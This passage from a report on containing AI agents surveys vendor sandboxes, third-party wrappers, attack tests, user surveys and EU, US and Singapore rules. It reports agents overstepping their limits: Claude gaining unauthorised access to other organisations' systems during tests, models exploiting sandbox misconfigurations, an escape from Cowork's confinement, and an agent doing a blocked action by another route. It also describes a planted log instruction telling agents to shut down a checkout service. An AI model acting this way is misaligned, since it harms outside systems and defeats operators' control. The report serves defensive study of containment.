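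Microsoft now runs the agent program in a trusted environment, and runs the tools and the model's code in a separate microVM for each agent. The microVM can reach only network destinations Microsoft has allowed. Real login credentials never enter the microVM; tools get placeholders, which a proxy outside swaps for the real ones. Claude Code's credential option also uses placeholders and a proxy, but each of Microsoft's placeholders works only once, for one operation at one destination.

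Microsoft and Anthropic both put the agent loop outside a virtual machine and the model's code inside. Anthropic did it for reliability and accepted what it considered a small reduction in security, while Microsoft did it for security, so that the model's code couldn't read or alter the program that governs it.

The effect on security depends on what else runs outside the virtual machine. Microsoft keeps the tools inside the microVM, and its trusted environment contains nothing from a user's desktop. In Cowork's local sessions, the file tools and local MCP servers run outside the virtual machine, on the same computer as the user's files.

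An operator could hardly have made Microsoft's split from outside the agent program, because it required changing how the program starts tools and how those tools log in.

The split also doesn't deal with all four failures. The agent that shut down the virtual machine, for example, had permission to do so. For now, Microsoft lets the agent read without asking, requires a person's approval for every change and blocks deletions. It is building a separate guard that would allow low-risk changes after considering the operation, its target and the evidence for it. Microsoft calls this guard the least settled part of the design. It is also still testing a filter to remove secrets that turn up in ordinary data, such as the customer's credential, before they reach the model. Microsoft says it recently closed a gap that let the agent carry out a blocked action by another route.

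### What vendors see and what they publish

Outsiders could not have collected most of this evidence. They can't count how many prompts users approve, and they could only have guessed why Cowork's agent loop moved. The vendors' admissions also deserve some trust, because a company gains little by inventing a failure in its own proxy.

A vendor chooses which failures to describe, and it has the most reason to choose those it has already fixed. Openness can also be good for business. Willison called Anthropic's account "fantastic" and decided because of it to try the company's sandbox runtime again. Press coverage adds little independent checking. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* attributes the figures to the company and reports no measurements of its own.

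The accounts are better evidence that a kind of failure can happen than of how often it happens. Anthropic doesn't say how many users its 93% figure covers or over what period. Microsoft describes four failures but doesn't say how many tasks its agent completed that year.

An account can also go out of date quickly. In May, Anthropic described its virtual machine software as dependable. In July, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* that outside researchers had shown how Cowork could escape its confinement and reach files on a Mac, and that Anthropic had only partly mitigated the problem.

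Even a vendor with all the records can overlook a failure. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Anthropic found these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed them in August while collecting material for METR, an outside evaluator, and found a fourth case. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

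Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that the company found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox tooling in recent internal evaluations. It also found several configuration mistakes that models had made use of, but none led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported in October that Anthropic had cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic's own report on the events behind that decision, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), omits the names of the organisations involved and some details of each case. Anthropic says it left these out at the organisations' request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are sound reasons, but the omissions prevent outsiders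 from checking the company's judgement that the real-world impact was minimal.

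## Outside research: independent sandboxes, measurements and surveys

Outsiders have no access to a vendor's incident records, but they can run someone else's agent in a sandbox and see what it needs to work. Pirch and colleagues use "wrapper" for a product that runs an existing agent unchanged in a secured environment. They say developers build wrappers because adding security to a finished agent is difficult and error-prone, and removing features makes the agent less useful.

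### SideKernel: a virtual machine around Claude Code

Prasakis built SideKernel as a practicum project at the Georgia Institute of Technology. When a user types `sclaude` in a project folder on a Mac, SideKernel starts a new Linux microVM, shares the folder with it and launches Claude Code inside the microVM, so the sandbox boundary encloses the whole agent program.

A fresh microVM has no access to the user's home directory, keychain or clipboard, so SideKernel has to replace them one by one:

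- It reads Claude Code's login from the Mac's keychain, with the user's approval. A proxy outside the microVM then adds the login to Claude Code's requests.
- It copies in the user's plugins, agent definitions and *skills* (written instructions for particular tasks) before the microVM starts.
- It passes text between the clipboards in both directions, and images from the Mac to Claude Code.
- It lets Claude request a file from elsewhere on the Mac, which the user can approve or refuse.

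The result is close to an ordinary session, and Prasakis did not have to change Claude Code. But the features that make it convenient also weaken the isolation. Prasakis accepts that the agent can read, change or destroy anything in the project folder. SideKernel also makes any network port opened inside the microVM available on the Mac, so a malicious agent could offer harmful services there. Users can save the packages and settings from one session for later ones, and the saved copy would presumably include anything harmful the agent had installed.

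SideKernel's network control is a single switch that blocks every outbound connection except the one to `api.anthropic.com`. SideKernel can't allow other destinations while the switch is on, so a user whose project needs to download a package has to turn it off and allow all outbound connections.

The microVM runs Linux, so developers can't use it to test native Mac applications, and some Mac commands are missing. Programs inside it also get no notification when someone edits a shared file on the Mac, which could affect tools that rebuild a project after each change. The four other sandboxes that Prasakis managed to test had the same fault.

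Prasakis ran 23 tests on each of five sandboxes: SideKernel, Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox, Shuru and SmolVM. Each test checked whether the sandbox has a built-in way to do something, such as keep installed packages after a restart. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, and the other three each passed 12. A sixth product, VibeBox, did not run on either of two Macs.

These scores count useful features and are weak evidence of security. Prasakis also wrote the tests from the same user complaints that guided SideKernel's design, and scored them alone. The paper acknowledges this bias. It gives no figures for start-up time, memory or speed, and SideKernel has had no formal security review.

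SideKernel works only with Claude Code. To support Codex or Copilot, Prasakis would have to find out where each one keeps its login and add-ons, and would probably have to update SideKernel whenever a vendor moved them.

### Docker Sandboxes

Docker makes a similar product for several agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Copilot CLI. Most of what is known about it comes from Docker, and outsiders can't check those claims against the code because the product is closed-source.

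Docker (2026) announced the microVM version on 30 January. It said it had decided against operating-system sandboxes because they interrupt work and differ between platforms, full virtual machines because they are slow and need manual setup, and ordinary containers because they cause trouble when the agent itself has to run Docker. Docker therefore puts a separate copy of its container software inside each microVM, so that Docker commands can run inside the boundary, which they can't do in Claude Code's built-in sandbox.

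According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, the usual start command gives the agent write access to the current project folder, including its `.claude` and `.codex` settings and its Git hooks, which can later run commands on the host. Docker tells users to review these files as they would a contribution from someone they don't trust. Claude Code's own sandbox stops commands from changing the project's agent settings, so Docker's sandbox protects those settings less by default, although its boundary is stronger.

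Docker also offers a clone mode, in which the agent works on a private copy and can't write to the original. The agent can still read everything in the original folder, including password files that Git ignores.

MCP servers that a user registers locally with Docker's gateway run on the host, outside the microVM. Private SSH keys, which programs use to log in to other machines, also stay on the host, but by default any process in the sandbox can use them to authenticate.

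Docker turns off the agent's approval prompts by default, arguing that the sandbox already addresses the usual reasons for having them. This argument is fair for the parts of the computer outside the project folder, but weaker for the folder itself and any online account the agent can reach, because the sandbox leaves those open by design.

Some users object that Docker keeps `~/.claude` out of its sandboxes. In *Docker Sandbox + Claude*, a thread on Docker's forum, a user complained that nobody should have to abandon their existing Claude setup and plugins to try the product. A reply explained that sharing the folder might not help, because Docker makes it appear at the same path inside the sandbox as on the host. Claude Code looks for its settings in the home directory of the sandbox's own user, which has a different path.

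Docker has worked around this assumption in more than one way. An earlier version, described in Docker's *Configure Claude Code*, kept data for Claude Code in a separate storage volume and linked to it from the sandbox user's home directory. The current version has a shared store for skills, into which users can copy their existing ones, and an optional setting for pasting images. Prasakis had found comparable features only in SideKernel, so that comparison is already partly out of date.

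Other incompatibilities come from the operator's network, repositories and signing requirements. According to Docker's troubleshooting guide, certificate errors can occur on company networks that inspect encrypted traffic, and file operations can be slow in large repositories. Some common keys for signing commits are unavailable in the sandbox, so a company that requires signatures from those keys has to sign the agent's work outside the sandbox.

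An operator with a strict firewall must also allow nine addresses for Docker's own use, two of them for usage data. Companies must pay for a separate subscription to manage policies centrally. A wrapper can thus make an operator less dependent on the agent's vendor, but the operator then also depends on the wrapper's vendor.

The University of Cambridge's *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes* describes a trial of this approach in the university's IT division and calls it provisional, not an agreed standard.

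### NemoClaw, a wrapper that outsiders attacked

NVIDIA released NemoClaw, a wrapper for OpenClaw, in March 2026. It runs the unmodified agent in a container, prevents the agent from changing its own configuration and filters its connections. Pirch and colleagues tested NemoClaw, so the evidence about it is more independent than Docker's descriptions or Prasakis's scores.

One study ran 16 kinds of attack against each of four agents, mostly with the recommended default settings, and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. All 16 succeeded against OpenClaw alone, and 11 succeeded against NemoClaw, which adds a wrapper around OpenClaw. The wrapper stopped attempts to overwrite the agent's code, change its configuration, collect stored credentials, read secrets from its environment and fetch arbitrary web pages.

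Most of the 11 successful attacks did not need to cross the outside boundary. One user could read or alter another user's data because OpenClaw handles all users' sessions in the same program. An attacker could also make the agent message strangers through the chat service it needs for its work. An outside boundary can't separate users whose data the vendor keeps together inside it, so the vendor would have to change the agent to separate them.

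These results do not show how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. Pirch and colleagues chose direct attacks to test particular protections, and some of those attacks would not arise in a setup with one user. But the comparison with plain OpenClaw is useful because both setups use the same agent.

### Sandlock: confining commands on Linux

Sandboxing each command avoids much of the trouble with logins and home directories, because the agent program stays outside the sandbox. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes such a tool, which needs no administrator rights, container image or user namespace. Wang works for Multikernel Technologies, which publishes Sandlock as open-source software.

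Before a command starts, Sandlock turns fixed limits, such as which folders the command may write to, into Landlock and seccomp rules that the kernel enforces. Other decisions depend on what the command does while it runs. When it tries to connect to a server, for example, the kernel pauses the system call and hands it to a supervisor, a separate process outside the sandbox. The supervisor refuses the connection or makes it on the command's behalf, using its own copy of the address so that the command can't change the address after the check.

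Sandlock does not need user namespaces, so it avoids the restriction that stops bubblewrap on Ubuntu and in many containers. But Wang and Zheng tested it directly on a workstation, and whether it works inside a locked-down container is still unknown.

Sandlock does not start on Linux kernels older than 6.12, and it denies any operation that it can't check reliably. It fails closed in both cases, but operators whose machines run an older kernel can't use it.

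The measured overhead is small:

| Test | No sandbox | Sandlock | Docker |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Running a command that prints one word | About 1 ms | About 6 ms | About 44 times as long as Sandlock |
| Writing to Redis, a database, in requests per second | 75,500 | 75,200 | About 76% of the speed without a sandbox |
| Sending a short network message and getting a reply | 20 microseconds | 55 microseconds when the supervisor checks each message | 19 microseconds |

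The start-up time matters most for agents, which may run dozens of short commands a minute. The slower network messages hardly matter, because a single request to a model takes at least a tenth of a second. The Docker figures are for ordinary containers, not the microVMs in Docker Sandboxes.

Wang and Zheng also ran ten checks of whether Sandlock allowed and blocked the right things, and it passed all ten. Python, Node, the build tool make and the test runner pytest worked unmodified once Sandlock had access to their temporary folders. Coding agents often run these programs, but the experiments did not include a named agent. Wang and Zheng leave a systematic study of compatibility to later work.

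Sandlock also lets an operator limit web requests by type and path, as well as by destination. This would help with the problem Anthropic met in Cowork, where an approved address also accepted uploads to a stranger's account. These limits work on encrypted traffic only if the confined program trusts a certificate that Sandlock supplies. Operators must list each host name in full, and Sandlock looks up its address only once, at the start. This suits a short command better than an all-day session, during which a service might change its address.

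Another feature holds back a command's file changes until someone decides to keep or discard them. It can't take back anything the command has sent over the network.

Like other per-command sandboxes, Sandlock doesn't confine the agent program itself. Each command has to start through Sandlock. Wang and Zheng say this requires no change to the agent's loop, but an operator can set it up only if the product has a suitable place to insert another program. Alternatively, the agent program can confine itself after it starts, but this requires adding a call to Sandlock in its code, which only the vendor can do for a closed product.

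Wang and Zheng exclude kernel attacks from the threats they consider. They recommend a microVM instead for running hostile programs from many customers on one machine.

### A proposed architecture for Kubernetes

Companies often run their services on Kubernetes, software that manages containers across a group of machines called a cluster. Some now use agents to read the cluster's logs, diagnose faults and restart services. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes an architecture for such agents based on the assumption that an attacker already controls the agent.

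It has seven layers: separate identities for agents, permissions, isolation for code the model writes, network limits, a gateway for tools, protection of secrets, and monitoring. People approve risky actions, and budgets limit how many changes an agent can make. The agent can connect to the model and the gateway but has no direct route to the cluster's controls.

In one of the paper's examples, an attacker plants an instruction in a log for any agent that reads it to shut down a shop's checkout service. One agent reads the log and passes a summary to a second agent, which plans the work. If the second agent still tries to shut the service down, the gateway blocks the request because its rules forbid reducing a service to zero copies. If someone has misconfigured the gateway, the cluster enforces the same rule.

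Nobody has yet tested this proposal as a whole. Podala Narasimha evaluates the design by reasoning through four attacks like this one, and reports no attack success rates, delays or costs. The experiments are left to future work, including running attacks with each layer on and off and counting how many approvals people would have to give.

The operator's workload would depend on the cloud provider. According to Podala Narasimha, in late 2026 Google offered a managed sandbox for agents, based on the open-source Agent Sandbox project, and Microsoft offered managed virtual machines for containers. Amazon's customers had to install and maintain the isolation software themselves. They also needed another product to set up a list of allowed websites, because Amazon's own network rules could not permit destinations by name.

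The architecture suits an agent whose tools the operator can run separately, behind the gateway. Claude Code reads and edits files within its own process, so an operator would probably have to turn off its file tools and supply others. Podala Narasimha also accepts that data can still leave through the connection to the model, which the agent needs in order to work.

### What each design needs from the vendor

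| Design | What the boundary encloses | What people tested | What it depends on |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| SideKernel | All of Claude Code | 23 features, with Claude Code | Knowing where Claude Code keeps its login and add-ons |
| Docker Sandboxes | The whole agent, except local MCP servers | The same 23 features | Support from Docker for each agent's login and setup |
| NemoClaw | All of OpenClaw | 16 attacks | OpenClaw running under restrictions it wasn't designed for |
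| Sandlock | Individual commands | Speed, ten access checks and common programming tools | A way to start the agent's commands through Sandlock |
| Kubernetes architecture | The agent, its tools and its code, separately | Nothing yet | Tools that can run behind a gateway |

SideKernel and NemoClaw are good evidence that an outsider can enclose a popular agent without the vendor's help. But each is built around one product, so the work doesn't transfer easily to others. Sandlock avoids most of that product-specific work by leaving the agent program unconfined.

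The tests don't measure whether an agent completes as much work inside the boundary as outside it, which most operators would want to know. A sandbox can pass every feature test and still make a long task fail when one tool can't reach a file or server. The prototypes also don't show how many people tried to build something similar and gave up, since those attempts rarely become papers.

### How many people use a sandbox

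Before building SideKernel, Prasakis surveyed 80 people online, 68 of whom used coding agents. Among those 68 users, 26 (38.2%) ran their agents in an isolated environment, 7 had stopped doing so and 35 had never done so.

Prasakis recruited survey respondents through professional contacts, a start-up community in Zurich and Georgia Tech's online groups. A third of the agent users worked in cybersecurity. Prasakis therefore thinks the true share is probably much lower than 38.2%, and treats the survey as an informal guide to what users want.

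The figure also depends on what counts as a sandbox. Seven of the 35 people who had never used one said the sandbox built into their agent was sufficient. If they all had it switched on, 33 of the 68, or 49%, had some kind of boundary. But 59 of the 68 used Claude Code, whose built-in sandbox is off by default, so some of the seven may have had less protection than they thought.

The 35 people who had never used a sandbox could give more than one reason:

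| Reason | Number of people |
| :- | :- |
| Had never considered it | 21 |
| Did not know of a good option | 11 |
| Thought the benefit was not worth the effort | 9 |
| Thought the agent's built-in sandbox was sufficient | 7 |
| Looked into it and found it too difficult | 4 |

Lack of interest or awareness was therefore a much more common reason than a failed attempt. Making agents easier to contain would probably not, by itself, persuade the 21 people who had never considered it, but a sandbox that was on by default might reach them.

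Of the 33 current and former sandbox users, eight had trouble with network connections, eight had to set up their tools and logins from scratch, and seven found it hard or slow to share files with the host. However, nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties.

Of the seven people who had stopped using a sandbox, six said the security benefit was not worth the effort. The survey has no better measure of how many operators gave up, but seven people are far too few for an estimate. The answers also don't show whether the sandbox or the agent caused the effort. Someone who had to set up their logins again may have had a poor sandbox, an agent that keeps its login in an awkward place, or both.

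### How many products disclose containment

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined what developers publish about 30 widely used agents. It found that developers documented sandboxing or virtual machine isolation for 9 of them, mainly developer tools and browser agents. Of the 13 products for automating business tasks, 7 offered optional *guardrails* (checks on what the agent may do) but had no documented sandboxing or other containment.

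The researchers used public documents, websites and demonstrations available by 31 December 2025, and did not test any of the products' protections. At least two people checked each entry. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only 4 of the 30 sent substantive comments.

The other 21 agents may therefore have containment that their developers had not described. Many agents run on the developer's own servers, where customers would not see a sandbox even if there was one. HubSpot's agents, for example, mostly work with a company's internal databases and tools, which Staufer and colleagues consider a natural limit on the harm they can do outside the company. Some companies may also have published more since the end of 2025.

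The index favours general-purpose products from large or well-known developers. It includes Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, which can do general work through code, but leaves out tools that only help with programming. Its results suggest that the coding agents described in most public accounts of containment are better documented than other agents. Claude Code was the only one of the 30 agents for which the researchers found information in all eight safety categories.

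The index records the protections that a developer describes, but a documented sandbox doesn't show whether an operator can contain the product. A product can have a good sandbox of its own and still fail inside an operator's container, as Codex did, while a product with no sandbox may run without trouble in a virtual machine.

Staufer and colleagues also looked at whether someone can stop a running agent. They found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. They found none for four others that could act autonomously, including HubSpot's agents and IBM's watsonx. On some business platforms, the only choices were to stop every agent at once or withdraw an agent from use.

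## Laws and standards: what they ask of agent vendors and operators

A vendor can move its agent's files or change its sandbox's limits in any release unless a law or contract forbids it. As of December 2026, two EU laws, the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, set rules for the design of such products. Neither requires vendors to build agents that others can confine. Both impose duties that come close to this, but most of those duties start in December 2027 or later. In the United States, federal work on agent standards is voluntary, and the main state laws on advanced AI cover how developers manage and report risks.

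The AI Act calls a company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market a *provider*, and an organisation that uses the system in its work a *deployer*. The provider is usually the vendor and the deployer is usually the operator, but an operator can become a provider under the Act without writing any code. The Act also uses the word "sandbox", but to mean a supervised programme in which companies test AI systems with a regulator.

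### The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems

The Act's strictest design rules cover *high-risk* systems. A system can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift, or if its provider intends it for a use on the Act's list, such as screening job applicants. The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed these rules until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

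Lawmakers gave the lack of technical standards as one reason for the delay. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, the European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and have so far published one standard, on quality management. If a system follows such a standard, authorities will presume that it complies with the law. Until the other standards are published, a vendor can't look up what will count as adequate human oversight.

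Agents already on sale when the rules start are exempt unless their designs later change significantly. Agent programs change every few weeks, so most may not stay exempt for long, but the article doesn't define a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their designs don't change.

Writing software is not on the list of high-risk uses, so most coding agents probably fall outside these rules. General office agents are more likely to be covered. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft guidelines clarify which AI systems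 are high risk* (2026) reports that the draft, from May 2026, also treats several connected systems as one. An agent that only collects data for a hiring system could therefore be covered too. The guidelines will not be binding even when final.

The European Commission's *Article 14* (text as of July 2026) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons". The people overseeing a system must be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state.

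This would be a real change for some products, since Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop four of the autonomous agents in their index. It also requires more than an operator can do alone, because an operator can kill a process on their own machine but only the vendor can make sure that the agent stops cleanly.

A boundary works even when nobody is watching, whereas a stop button depends on a person, who usually presses it only after seeing something go wrong. An agent could pass a test for a stop button and still require write access to a folder of old transcripts before it will start.

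Article 14 does allow for outside containment. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or identify measures "appropriate to be implemented by the deployer". A vendor could therefore name a container with a network allowlist as a measure for the deployer, and would then have trouble arguing that the agent needn't work in one. But Article 14 gives operators no right to insist that the vendor do this.

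The European Commission's *Article 26* requires operators to follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to competent people with the authority to act, and monitor the system. Operators must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, "to the extent such logs are under their control". If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a serious enough risk, they must tell the vendor or distributor and the authorities, and suspend its use.

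**Rules for models.** The Act also regulates the general-purpose models that agents run on. Those rules already apply, but they don't cover the agent program. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which model providers can sign to help show compliance, covers models that pose systemic risk "and not AI systems". *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has used its powers over model providers to ask OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had recently and how they have changed their security and safety practices since. The answers may lead to better containment inside those companies, but they give operators no new rights.

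The EU has barely begun work on agents specifically. The Omnibus lists "Agentic AI" as an emerging technology in the codes that determine what the bodies assessing high-risk systems may assess, but this adds no requirement for the agents. On 16 November 2026, members of the Act's Advisory Forum discussed agents as a possible subject for future advice.

### A worked case: an agent that screens job applicants

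Suppose that in 2028 a company in the EU runs an agent on its own server to sort job applications. The agent's vendor decides where the agent keeps its state files, which sandbox it starts and which settings an administrator can lock. The company wants the agent to read one folder of applications and connect only to the model. But the agent needs to write to its folder in the home directory, which also holds transcripts from other projects, and its built-in sandbox won't start in the company's container.

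Screening applicants is a listed use, so the high-risk rules apply. The duties of the vendor and the operator depend on how the vendor has described the product. Under Article 25, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, an operator becomes the provider if it changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk.

| Duty | Vendor offers the agent for recruitment, or for everything | Vendor offers it for something else, but hasn't ruled out high-risk use | Vendor has clearly ruled out high-risk use |
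| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Design the system so that people can oversee and stop it | Vendor | Operator | Operator |
| Get the system assessed before use | Vendor | Operator | Operator |
| Assign people to oversee it, monitor it and suspend it | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| Supply information about the agent | Vendor, in the instructions for use | Vendor, with documentation and technical access | Nobody |
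| Make the agent run inside the operator's container | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

The operator gets the most help in the case in the middle column, where the vendor must give the new provider "reasonably expected technical access", including access for testing, and tell it about known limitations and failure modes. A list of the paths and network addresses that the agent needs would plausibly count as necessary information. The Omnibus made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. But the duty is to inform and assist, and Article 25 doesn't mention changing the product. The vendor can also cite its trade secrets, which the article protects.

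The operator is worst off in the right-hand column. There, the operator takes on the design duties for a program whose design it doesn't control, and the vendor doesn't have to give it documents or access. A cautious vendor has good reason to seek this result by excluding high-risk uses from the start. The exclusion protects people if operators respect it, but an operator that ignores it takes on duties it probably can't meet.

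If the company sells its screening system to others, it will also need a written agreement with its component suppliers covering the technical access it needs. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless they supply general-purpose models. With an open-source agent such as OpenClaw, the company might have no claim on the agent program's developers, but it could read and change the code.

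**Replacing the vendor's sandbox.** The company could turn off the agent's own sandbox and rely on its container. If the vendor's instructions say to keep the sandbox on, turning it off may breach the duty to follow them, even if the container is stronger. Article 26 preserves the operator's freedom to organise "its own resources and activities" when carrying out the vendor's oversight measures, but doesn't specify whether the operator may substitute its own. A vendor can remove the doubt by documenting the arrangement, as OpenAI does for Codex in containers.

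For an operator that isn't already the provider, changing the agent program to move its state files is riskier than running the program in an outside container. Under Article 25, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system becomes its provider. A container leaves the program unchanged, so using one seems less likely to count as a substantial modification. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could settle this.

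**Keeping logs.** The company may want to delete the agent's transcripts early to protect other projects, but if they count as automatic logs, it has to keep them for six months. It would then need to copy them to a place the agent can't reach and delete the originals. This wouldn't be necessary if the vendor stored logs apart from working files, but neither Article 25 nor Article 26 requires that.

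A company that runs an agent on its own server can suspend it without anyone's help by stopping the process and withdrawing the agent's login. If the agent runs in a cloud service, the company depends on the controls the vendor provides.

Suspension also stops more than some problems require. Suppose the company discovers that the agent has been reading other applicants' files in old transcripts. It would probably prefer to block that folder and keep using the agent. If the program can't run with the folder blocked, the company can stop using it or find another product, and it can report the risk and hope for a fix. Neither article requires the vendor to make the program work with the folder blocked, or to give notice before an update moves the files that the company's rules protect.

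**Who enforces the rules.** Vendors and operators may also answer to different authorities. Under the Omnibus, the Commission's AI Office supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, as Anthropic did for Claude Code. Other companies that use those systems stay under national supervision. If a national authority thinks the fault lies in the product, it can ask the AI Office to act. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will, and a company may have to keep a hiring system switched off during that time.

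### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), covers "products with digital elements", which include commercial software that customers install. Its coverage doesn't depend on how customers use the software, so it should include the many coding agents that the AI Act's high-risk rules miss. Most of the Cyber Resilience Act applies from 11 December 2027, according to Prighter's *Entry into force and application* (2025). Duties to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents started on 11 September 2026.

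An annex to the law, which Prighter's *Essential Cybersecurity Requirements* reproduces, requires manufacturers to ship products "with a secure by default configuration" unless a business customer has agreed otherwise for a tailor-made product. Codex's sandbox is on by default, while Claude Code's is off. A regulator could see Claude Code's default as a breach, but Anthropic could reply that approval prompts are also a secure default, and the annex doesn't settle whether they are.

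Manufacturers must also "limit attack surfaces, including external interfaces", which could apply to the ways an agent takes in outside text and code, such as MCP servers and hooks in a downloaded project. They must also protect a product's configuration against changes the user hasn't authorised, and this requirement comes closest to addressing the problem of state files. If an agent reads a malicious instruction and rewrites its own list of permissions, the user hasn't really authorised the change. But the vendor can deal with this inside the product, for example by blocking sandboxed commands from changing those files, as Claude Code does. It doesn't have to arrange the files so that an operator can protect them from outside.

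Manufacturers must also provide security updates separately from new features "where technically feasible". This less obvious requirement might help operators more. Operators now often have to install both together, so a release that fixes a sandbox vulnerability may also move a settings file and break the operator's rules. With separate updates, they could install the fix immediately and test the new file location later.

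All these requirements leave room for judgement, because they apply "where applicable" and on the basis of a risk assessment that the manufacturer carries out itself. Most of them protect the product from attackers rather than protecting everything else from the product, which is the purpose of containment. The annex has one requirement that does serve this purpose, which is that products minimise their negative impact on the availability of services provided by other devices or networks. That would cover an agent that floods a server with requests, but not one that reads a folder it shouldn't.

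Vendors often respond to the limits of their sandboxes by telling operators to add a container. Sorena's Q&A on the law reports that, under draft Commission guidance, instructions can't make up for shortcomings in a product's design. If the final guidance keeps that position, a warning in the documentation will be a weaker defence for an agent that is unsafe as shipped. That position wouldn't by itself require the agent to run well in the container.

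A high-risk AI system that meets the requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of the EU's AI Act, where the two sets of requirements overlap. For agents used in recruitment or credit, regulators' reading of "secure by default" may therefore affect compliance with both laws.

### The United States and Singapore

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production*, 2026). NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation leads it. According to ExecutiveGov, the initiative is meant to promote industry-led standards, support open-source protocols for agents, and advance research on agent security and identity. Containment would fit under security, but none of the three priorities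 commits NIST to a containment standard.

The centre has also asked the public for information on how to secure agents. The law firm Pillsbury thinks NIST's work could influence what buyers demand of suppliers and what supervisors expect of regulated industries. That is plausible, because many companies already use NIST's AI risk framework voluntarily. A large customer whose purchasing terms required agents to run in its own container could get a vendor's attention sooner than a new law would.

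NIST is also adapting SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, to AI. A concept paper from August 2025 proposed separate selections of controls for single agents and for groups of agents. These controls cover how an organisation secures the systems it runs. Federal agencies generally have to apply the catalogue, so an agency may have to restrict an agent's privileges even though the vendor has no matching duty to make the agent work with fewer.

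State laws place duties on model developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require large developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). None of these duties covers where an agent keeps its files, whether its sandbox is on or how it behaves in a customer's container. They could affect product design indirectly. SB 53 obliges a large developer to follow the framework it publishes, so a developer that promised containable agents there would have to keep that promise, though it isn't required to make one.

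Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data before they deploy it, and to decide which actions need a person's approval. This is much closer to containment than anything in the American state laws. But the framework is voluntary, and an organisation that follows it still has to find a product that works within those limits.

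### Standards for creating sandboxes

Each supplier of sandboxes has its own commands for creating one, connecting it to a network and deleting it, so an agent written for one supplier doesn't work with another. OpenSandbox, an open-source project, offers a common interface. It is now a project of the Agentic AI Foundation (*The Sandbox as an Agent Primitive*, 22 October 2026). The Linux Foundation formed that body in December 2025 with founding contributions from two of the main agent vendors, Anthropic and OpenAI, and from the payments company Block (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025).

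Suppose a coding agent needs to download a project and run its tests. With OpenSandbox, it works like this:

1. The agent, or a program that coordinates it, asks a server for a sandbox with a particular configuration.
2. The server checks the request and passes it to Docker or Kubernetes, which creates the sandbox.
3. The agent sends commands and file operations to a small program inside the sandbox, which carries them out and returns the results.
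4. OpenSandbox deletes the sandbox when the work is finished or its time runs out.

The same interface can pause, resume and copy a sandbox. With it, an operator could move from Docker to Kubernetes without waiting for the vendor to change the agent, and put its own limits on the server that handles the requests. Someone responsible for oversight could pause the sandbox without the agent's cooperation.

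However, the agent has to be written to use the interface. Codex, for instance, would keep using bubblewrap until OpenAI or somebody else changed the code. The foundation's announcement doesn't list any agent vendor that has adopted OpenSandbox.

In the foundation's example, the agent requests the sandbox, so the agent program can stay outside it. Pausing the sandbox then stops the commands but not the agent. An operator could instead use OpenSandbox to create a container for the whole agent program. The interface makes that container easier to create but doesn't help the program run inside it. An agent that crashes when it can't write to the home directory will crash in this container too.

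The Agent Sandbox project, part of the Kubernetes community, has a similar aim for companies that already use Kubernetes. As Podala Narasimha describes it, the project adds a new type of object to the cluster called a `Sandbox`, a single isolated workload that keeps its identity and data over time. Administrators can write templates for sandboxes and keep a pool of sandboxes already started, because a separate sandbox for each session is practical only if it is ready quickly. The paper's example uses version `v1alpha1`, an early interface that may still change.

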